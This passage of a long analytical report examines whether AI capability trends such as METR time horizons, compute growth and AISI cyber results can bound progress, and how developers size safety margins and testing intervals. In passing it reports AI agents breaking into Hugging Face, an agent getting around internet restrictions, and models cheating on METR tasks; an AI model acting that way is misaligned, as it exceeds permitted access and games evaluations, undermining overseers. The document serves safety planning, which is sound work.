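Training compute is a physical quantity, so it has no ceiling and does not depend on the choice of tasks. But the data are incomplete, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. There are no good outside estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, the models needed to show whether the trend has continued. If outsiders can estimate only some of the training runs, the largest run in their data may also be smaller than the largest actual run.

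Even a complete series of training compute data could miss important progress. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. A chart of the largest training runs would have shown no increase when GPT-5 appeared, although METR estimated that it had the longest time horizon of any model up to then.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between the start of 2025 and October. Over the same period, the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without larger training runs, so a regulator who had used the size of training runs to bound capability in 2025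 would have missed much of them.

According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time as another possible guide to the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Measuring it requires no long tasks or human timings. But base models have not yet had their later training, so this measure would probably miss much of what reasoning training adds.

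### Reasoning models and spending on inference

Reasoning models get better results by working through a problem at length before answering, which takes more *inference compute*, the computing needed to run a model after training. Developers train them with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Reasoning models arrived partway through all three series, and no one could have predicted from the earlier data how much they would add.

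The faster progress since 2024 could also be a temporary boost. If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of the cost of training a model, the developer can increase it tenfold for 9% more money. Once it makes up half the cost, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. If cheap early increases produced much of the progress since 2024, the rate should fall as they run out. Bengio and colleagues, however, think the success of reasoning models suggests that there are more clever techniques to discover, and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

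A model's time horizon also depends on inference compute. METR limits how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may use on a task, and checks whether the limit was high enough. The horizon therefore measures performance at a particular level of spending. Users who spend more may get better results than METR measured, and the best results may cost too much for some users.

### AI doing AI research

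If AI systems speed up AI research, the rate of progress will itself depend on past progress. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on easily measured tasks. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement.)

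Part of the evidence is a chart of Anthropic's test scores, which becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The chart includes three internal models that were better than any public model. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding the newest internal models favours a lasting acceleration and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Someone who saw only the public models could therefore reasonably have concluded that the underlying rate had not changed.

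The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which a company can do without speeding up the frontier. That would fit the steady rate of Epoch AI's index.

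OpenAI's own figures show large but uneven gains. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

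METR's logistic formula can roughly convert those four percentages into time horizons. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical task lengths for the two groups, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are weak evidence on their own because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups. But Naam, who used OpenAI's results across a range of task lengths and adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also got 16 minutes for OpenAI. He got about nine minutes for Google.

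The difference between 50% and 80% success rates matters for research. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can quickly check its work, but it saves little time if checking takes nearly as long as doing the task. Naam calculates that benchmark trends put the 80% horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal results and 41 times higher than Google's, and he thinks the gap is growing.

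A METR experiment on improving AI training also found modest gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. Each run could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR very roughly estimated that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4%. However, the newest models tested made some progress where the oldest made none, and the test did not include the latest generation.

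In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers judged none of the designs useful. If research depends on choosing good questions as well as writing code, the need for this kind of work could limit how much AI speeds up research.

Small feedback effects can become large, and they are difficult to see at first. If a horizon now doubles in four months and keeps that pace, it will be 32 times as long after 20 months. It will be about 96 times as long if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, but only about 19 times as long if each takes 10% more. After 40 months, the steady trend has doubled ten times and the slowing one about seven. The accelerating trend has no finite value by then, because infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Real limits would prevent this, but the past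 trend can't show where they are. A 10% change from one doubling to the next would be nearly undetectable when horizon estimates have twofold margins of error.

### Power, chips, money and pauses

Developers can't keep increasing computing power at the same rate indefinitely. If the largest training run costs $1 billion today, its compute grows fourfold a year, and each dollar buys 40% more computing every year, the largest run would cost about $190 billion after five years. The company would also need enough chips and electricity. If spending grows more slowly, either compute growth has to slow or chips have to improve faster. Inference faces similar limits. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 a day.

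Limits on compute would probably slow progress, but not necessarily straight away. Developers could respond by improving their algorithms, and capabilities advanced a long way in 2025 without larger training runs. However, if AI research depends on large experiments, a shortage of chips would also limit how much AI systems can speed up that research.

In 2026 developers also slowed down deliberately. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It paused further training in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a two-week delay lowers it on a given date by only about 7%. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, according to thezvi.

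A longer pause would matter more but would be hard to interpret. If companies keep improving models they do not release, the public trend will flatten while the underlying one continues. If they withhold models for being dangerously capable, the missing points are likely to be among the highest. A planner could then mistake a safety measure for a slowdown and reduce the margin at the wrong time.

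### The case for relying on the trends

Even with these weaknesses, exponential curves have described several years of AI progress well. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Fitting an S-curve to only the early, exponential part would make the estimated ceiling very sensitive to small changes in the data.

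The errors are also small compared with the growth. By Timothy Lee's figures, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 1,440-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings. If the 12-hour figure is off by a factor of two, the average doubling time changes by about a tenth. Even Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal results is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the gap stayed constant, the real-world trend would follow the benchmark trend with a delay, so Naam's evidence that the gap is growing is a more serious objection than its size.

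The trends have also continued through large changes in how developers make progress. The best models kept improving at a roughly exponential rate as the main source of improvement shifted from larger training runs towards reinforcement learning and inference. Companies have strong reasons to look for new methods when the old ones stop working, which may make the overall trend steadier than the gains from any one method. This is a good reason to use the recent trend as a central forecast for the next year or two.

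This trend is weaker evidence for a bound because its rate roughly doubled once during the period, and nothing in the earlier data indicated when that would happen. If such breaks occur at random with a constant average frequency, one break in seven years gives a simplest estimate of a 25% chance of at least one more in the next two years. But a single break is too little data to estimate the frequency well, so the 95% range for that chance runs from under 1% to about 80%.

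## Upper bounds drawn from a trend, and how they have held

Even if a trend never breaks, later values will stray from the projected line, because progress is uneven and forecasters never know its average rate exactly. An upper bound needs a margin for both, and the margin must be wider the further ahead the bound reaches. There is good evidence from older technologies on how fast the margin must grow, and some early evidence on how well bounds and forecasts for AI have held.

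### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of technologies such as transistors, industrial chemicals and solar panels. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*, in which each year's change is a fixed average plus a random shock:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock, which has a standard deviation of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if costs end one year 10% above the expected path, they will on average stay about 10% above it.

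Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. The variance of the error is then:

K² · (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from future shocks, one per year. The t²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which has variance K²/m and is multiplied by t after t years. With five past changes, the forecast variance is 10K² at five years and 30K² at ten.

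Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10% a year, and K was 0.15. For a forecast to 2030, t is 17 and m is 33, so t + t²/m is 25.8, the variance is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.76. The log price should fall by 1.7, which takes the price to about $0.15. That fall is 2.2 standard deviations, so the formula gives a 1.3% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5%, because tests on past data had shown that the simple formula underestimated forecast errors.

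For these tests, Farmer and Lafond chose a past date, made a forecast from the five yearly changes before it, and compared the forecast with what happened. They did this for every possible date in 53 technologies, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Squared errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones for forecasts of three years or more. They had chosen the strength of the correlation to fit the errors, so only the match across different lengths of forecast is a real test. With the correction, the 95% range for the 2030 solar price runs from about $0.02 to $1.13.

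The choice of technologies probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

The formula also assumes that the average rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond found some support for this, since forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested. Some of the technologies had breaks in their trends, and the measured errors include them. But if the rate drifts at random, errors can grow much faster. If the yearly rate of decline in solar prices changed by about 2 percentage points a year, in either direction, the variance for 2030 would increase by about 0.71 and the chance of a higher price would rise from 5% to 10%.

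AI is also improving faster than anything in the sample. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold a year. Technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. If AI follows the same pattern, a bound on its progress needs a wider allowance than a similar bound for solar panels, though METR's bound reached only about six months ahead.

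Forecasters sometimes extend a trend over cumulative production instead of time, and some AI forecasters similarly use computing power in place of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with those based on time and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two therefore adds less confidence than agreement between independent forecasts would.

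### How often trends jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, counted large jumps in 38 historical trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a measure had been gaining 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Those weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had reached about twice TNT's power. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump, and the average rate was about one jump per trend per thousand years.

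AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a less selective sample of 50 technologies. It reports big jumps in 12 of them and includes a guess that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for large, clear jumps, or 4 in 50. The post suggests that even this rate may be too high.

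The rate of one in a thousand years is for jumps far larger than the one needed to break a bound on AI. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, even a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 250 million. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in either of the AI trends it studied, image recognition and chess, but one chess result was four years ahead of its trend. Four years of progress in the time horizon is a factor of more than 2,000. A jump of less than one year can break a bound set six months ahead, and AI Impacts did not count jumps that small.

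The evidence on growth rates in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is more useful for bounds. It reports that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts was rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when researchers found a new ceramic superconductor. The record jumped, then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a planner who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, and a bound that adds the jump but keeps the old growth rate would be too low.

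Some jumps are also predictable from a different trend. The speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic rose abruptly in 1957 with the first intercontinental missile. Rockets had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they couldn't affect this record until they could cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone could have forecast the jump by following rockets, but not by extending the trend for ships and planes.

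### METR's bound for OpenAI's models

METR's bound of November 2025 covered OpenAI's models until April 2026. METR calculated it in three steps:

1. It resampled its test data at random many times. Each sample gave an estimate of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, together with an estimate of the current horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each sample, it moved that model's date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had had a similarly capable model in private before the release. It then projected the horizon forward at that sample's growth rate.
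3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections.

That produced the worst-case figure of 13 hours 25 minutes. To reach this bound by the end of April, the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would have had to double about every 70 days, or every 96 days with the 60-day head start. METR thought that most other reasonable ways of extending the trend would give a bound below 20 hours. It also said that confidential information from OpenAI supported the 20-hour figure, but outsiders can't check this.

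The sampling covered uncertainty about the current horizon and the growth rate, but none of the three steps added random shocks between November and April, which t represents in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Real progress is uneven, so the chance of exceeding the figure was probably higher than the 2.5% implied by the percentile.

The bound also applied only if no algorithmic breakthrough or large increase in computing power broke the trend. If such breaks happen roughly once every seven years, the chance of another within six months is about 7%. If every break pushed the horizon above the bound, the chance of staying below it would fall from 97.5% to about 91%. A planner who quotes the bound without this condition therefore overstates the chance that it will hold.

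An earlier METR forecast of this kind, from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, covered only "incremental development", which METR defined as a gain in capability no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A larger gain could not have proved the forecast wrong, because it would have fallen outside the definition. METR recognised that this was circular and said it would define future forecasts by inputs such as time or computing power, as it did with the six-month period.

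An upper bound that applies only if the trend doesn't break could be hard to prove wrong, because if a model exceeds it, the bound's defenders can say the trend broke. They can be held to the forecast only if they define a break by its causes, as METR did, and outsiders can check whether those causes were present. But developers usually keep secret the details of their algorithms and computing power that outsiders would need to check this.

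### How the bound held

METR's later results for OpenAI models all fell well below 13 hours 25 minutes. Wikipedia's *METR* lists GPT-5.2 at 6 hours 34 minutes and GPT-5.3-Codex at 6 hours 30 minutes. Smith, in an article that gentic.news labels as AI-generated, gives about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 when METR counts cheating as failure. The table compares these models with two from Anthropic.

| Model | Developer | Added to METR's list | 50% time horizon |
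|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4 February 2026 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 20 February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10 April 2026 | about 5.7 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 20 February 2026 | 14 h 30 min at first, then 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 h |

The comparison needs an adjustment because METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, after it had set the bound. By Wikipedia's figures, the change raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon by 37%, from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the bound by the same proportion gives about 18 hours, though this conversion is rough because the new tasks may not affect every model equally. OpenAI's highest measured horizon was about half of the original bound and just over a third of the adjusted one.

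Progress at OpenAI was also uneven. On the new suite, the horizon rose by 66% between the November and December releases, compared with the roughly 17% a month implied by a doubling time of 131 days. The next two models on the list were no better than GPT-5.2. Random measurement error could explain some of this unevenness, but a forecast that assumes a smooth rise does not allow for it.

Anthropic's models came much closer to the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, although METR had not meant it to cover them. According to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new benchmark*, METR first put that model at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours. In February, a reader who took the bound as a limit for the whole industry would have thought a model had already passed it. The March correction lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, back below the bound, though the model had not changed.

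Other reasonable choices in the analysis would have lowered it further. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizon without the publicly available tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of public AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Fitting different curves to the same results gave horizons up to 35% lower.

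METR also calculates that when it estimated a task's length instead of timing people, about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too long, which makes the best models look better than they are. Using one rough method, METR estimated that removing this error would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

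*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another LessWrong post, argues that the test is too noisy to show progress over short periods. The test's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the models were released 15 months apart. The objection is partly right, but the models share tasks, so their errors are strongly correlated, and one model can be clearly ahead of another even when their ranges overlap. It is harder to tell whether a model is above or below a fixed number of hours, because an error in the length of the tasks can change the result.

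METR's list does not include GPT-5.5, which did unusually well on the British government's tests of cyber skills and may have been the OpenAI model that mattered most for the bound by April. The finding that OpenAI stayed below the bound therefore covers only the models METR measured, and excludes any unreleased models.

Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest to place. METR's evaluations take at least one or two weeks, so the early version probably existed before the end of April. Its horizon was above the original 13 hours 25 minutes, but METR considers measurements over 16 hours unreliable, so it is unclear whether it was also above the adjusted 18 hours. In November 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite, which a doubling time of 131 days would have raised to about 12 hours by the end of April. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that in February,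 so the best models were ahead of the central projection even though OpenAI's stayed far below their bound.

Two months later, how METR scored cheating mattered more than the trend. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counts it as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Allowing 40% for the scoring rule would have seemed enough in November 2025, but by June 2026 the difference was more than 20-fold.

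One success is also weak evidence that METR's method is reliable. A bound with a 30% chance of being exceeded would still hold 70% of the time. To have 95% confidence that the chance of exceeding a bound is no more than 10%, METR would need 29 independent bounds in a row to hold, which would take more than 14 years for a single company and six-month periods. Setting bounds for several companies would produce results sooner, but the results would not be independent, since a breakthrough that spread through the industry could push every company past its bound at once.

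The result is still useful evidence that the method did not badly underestimate OpenAI's pace. If it had, the measured models would probably have exceeded the bound, and they did not come close. METR also published the bound in advance, so it could not adjust it to fit the results. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The gap of half the bound is large enough that most of this imprecision would not change the result, as long as cheating counts as failure.

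### A cyber trend that kept speeding up

The trend measured by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been less stable. AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

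Revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 would alone have changed a planner's forecast a great deal. AISI's method gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Starting from there, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of about 45 minutes a year later, while 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. AISI described its curve as an imperfect summary of past results and explicitly not a prediction, so the new models did not break any bound that AISI had set, though they would have broken many that a reader might have drawn from the curve.

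AISI had checked whether its trend depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range shows how consistent the results were across existing models, all of which came from before the jump, so it is not a margin of error for future progress. The November estimate of 8 months was already far outside the range, and the next two models were above the trend.

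It is not clear how far above the trend Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, because AISI had few tasks long enough to test their limits. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too when AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI doesn't know whether the results are a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Grace's pattern, in which jumps tend to come with changes in the growth rate, is some reason to prepare for the faster trend.

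AISI's token limit also lowers the measured horizons. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new models, although it uses up to 100 million in some other tests. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. An attacker using more tokens could therefore exceed a bound based on the limited test.

A model can also improve between measurements without getting a new name. AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks, where each attack requires a long series of steps. It became the first model to complete an attack on the second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended company. But a planner who assumes that capability rises only with new model releases may check the bound too late.

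### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Experts can use information that a trend line leaves out, but their forecasts have not consistently been more reliable as upper bounds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to forecast AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

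An event with an 8.6% chance will sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone wouldn't prove the experts wrong. Several errors in the same direction are more worrying, although they aren't independent, since faster general progress would raise all the scores together. Asking more experts doesn't correct an error that most of them share. Farmer and Lafond list shared information, herding and vested interests among the reasons experts can be biased, and mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

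*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described AI systems taking over AI research and improving very quickly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They were grading their own work, but they had little reason to exaggerate how much they had overestimated progress.

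Underestimating progress has different consequences for a planner than overestimating it. A planner who set an upper bound at the median expert forecast would have seen progress exceed it within three years. A bound based on the pace of *AI 2027* would have stayed above the measured average through 2025, but a planner using it might have paid for precautions earlier than necessary. Neither forecast was meant as an upper bound, and a planner who used *AI 2027* as one would still have had to decide how likely progress was to exceed it.

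## How AI safety margins are sized from capability and compute trends

A safety margin has to cover any measurement error, plus the growth in capabilities between one test and the time when safeguards are in place. A developer that tests a model today may not test another for months. If the next result is worrying, the developer needs more time to put safeguards in place, and its models may keep improving in the meantime.

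### The arithmetic of growth and delay

Suppose capability doubles every d days. The developer tests every g days and takes r days to respond, and the true level may be up to e times the measured one. To be safe until the response is complete, the measured level must be below the level at which harm begins by a factor of at least:

e · 2^((g + r)/d)

Over a six-month gap between tests, growth alone would multiply the time horizon by about 1.9 at METR's longest doubling time of 196 days, by 2.6 at 131 days, and by 4.1 at 89 days.

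Anthropic's practice gives a rough idea of the response time. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month once a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A month and six weeks come to about 72 days. The last column of the table shows how low the measured horizon must be at testing if harm begins at a horizon of 40 hours, an illustrative figure.

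| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth with 72 more days | Margin with a twofold measurement error | Highest safe measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.1 hours |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 5.2 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 2.8 hours |

Testing every three months instead of six would cut the margin in the last row from 14.5 to 7.1. But even a developer that tested continuously would need a margin of 3.5, because it would still take 72 days to respond and its measurements could be wrong by a factor of two.

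The margin needed is also very sensitive to changes in the pace of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast just after a test, the growth factor over the delay is squared. With an original doubling time of 131 days, growth over the full delay rises from 3.8-fold to almost 15-fold, and the margin needed rises from 7.7 to 29. A developer that sized its margin for the old pace would be protected for only half the delay.

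### Test triggers in compute and months

Developers can also schedule tests by how much their models' effective compute has grown. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the company's 2024 revision, quotes the original 2023 rule. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed the tests and a dangerous one. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still have a 1.5-fold buffer.

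Anthropic estimated that training compute for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year, for a combined 11.8-fold. At that rate, a fourfold jump takes nearly seven months, and the spare factor of 1.5 lasts another two months. Those two months are shorter than the 72 days in the example above and leave no room for measurement error.

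Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, which takes about three and a half months at the same rate. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which takes almost nine months, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It designed its early-warning tests to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. In a 2025 revision, it said it might test more often or adjust the alert level if the rate of progress made its buffer inadequate. This makes sense because a buffer of fixed size protects for less time as progress speeds up.

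In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reported problems with its sixfold buffer in the first year. It completed one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Anthropic also could not confidently predict how far a model was from danger, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

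The October 2024 revision dropped the sixfold figure. Staff would instead informally forecast how much further training and better use of the model would raise its test results before the next round. Anthropic also extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequency over quality in testing.

At a doubling time of 131 days, a six-month gap allows 1.6 times as much growth as a three-month gap. The longer gap is justified if better tests reduce the possible measurement error by more than that factor. Some of Anthropic's earlier tests could be improved because they had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. But Anthropic thought it unlikely that these omissions had caused it to underestimate its models substantially. If Anthropic was right, better tests would remove less error, which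 weakened the case for waiting longer.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects to a different part of the revision, in which Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had risen fourfold, and to run full tests if either had happened. The critique would have preferred a plain commitment to full tests at least every six months.

The compute trigger also missed some kinds of progress. Anthropic measured effective compute by a model's performance before its later training. For gains made after that point, it used the six-month interval because it had no better measure. That interval is the same however fast the later gains are. A trigger based only on training compute would not have brought the tests forward during Anthropic's recent acceleration, since METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

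### A threshold defined by the pace of progress

Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of progress. In version 2.2 of the policy, models would reach it if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth of about 35-fold a year by multiplying the 4.2-fold and 2.8-fold gains by a threefold gain from training and techniques applied after the main training run. Two such years give 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

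The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and doubling the pace squares any error in it. The threshold would be about 550-fold if the true gain was twofold, and about 2,200-fold if it was fourfold. An observer could therefore agree with Anthropic about what happened in a given year but disagree about whether that year met the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the comparison with 2018–2024 but dropped the numerical estimate. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had replaced the historical average too. Progress must now be at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to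 even greater acceleration. Alternatively, models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The new baseline makes a large difference. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Doubling the annual pace gives a threshold of about 16 points from the earlier rate and 30 from the later one, so ordinary progress since 2024 has nearly been fast enough to meet the lower threshold. The comparison is rough because the index does not measure effective compute and its early data cover only part of 2018–2024.

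Anthropic had a good reason to change its threshold, since one that ordinary progress can meet would not be much use for detecting automated research. But the change also means that fast progress in the past raises the pace that counts as alarming. Anthropic also would not count a steady or slowing overall pace as meeting the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, reasoning that the trend might then continue. A planner whose margin assumes a 131-day doubling time would be safe in that case, but one who waits for this threshold to be met before widening the margin could be far too late. If the horizon were doubling twice as fast, it would grow 6.9-fold in six months instead of 2.6-fold.

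A doubled pace is also hard to recognise while it is happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, so even after about a year of data the measurements alone could not show whether the pace had doubled. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

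In *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted acceleration. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

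If METR is right about July, Anthropic took at least 118 days to make the determination, long enough for a horizon with a 131-day doubling time to grow 1.9-fold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. Using expected as well as observed progress should shorten the delay, but it makes the decision depend on the forecast.

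OpenAI's 2025 framework set a higher bar, with two criteria for critical self-improvement. One was a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI called this a lagging indicator. At five times the pace implied by a 131-day doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about elevenfold in three months, so most safety margins would be gone by the time the acceleration was confirmed. The other criterion, an AI research agent better than any human, was meant to give earlier warning.

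### What version 3 did to the margin

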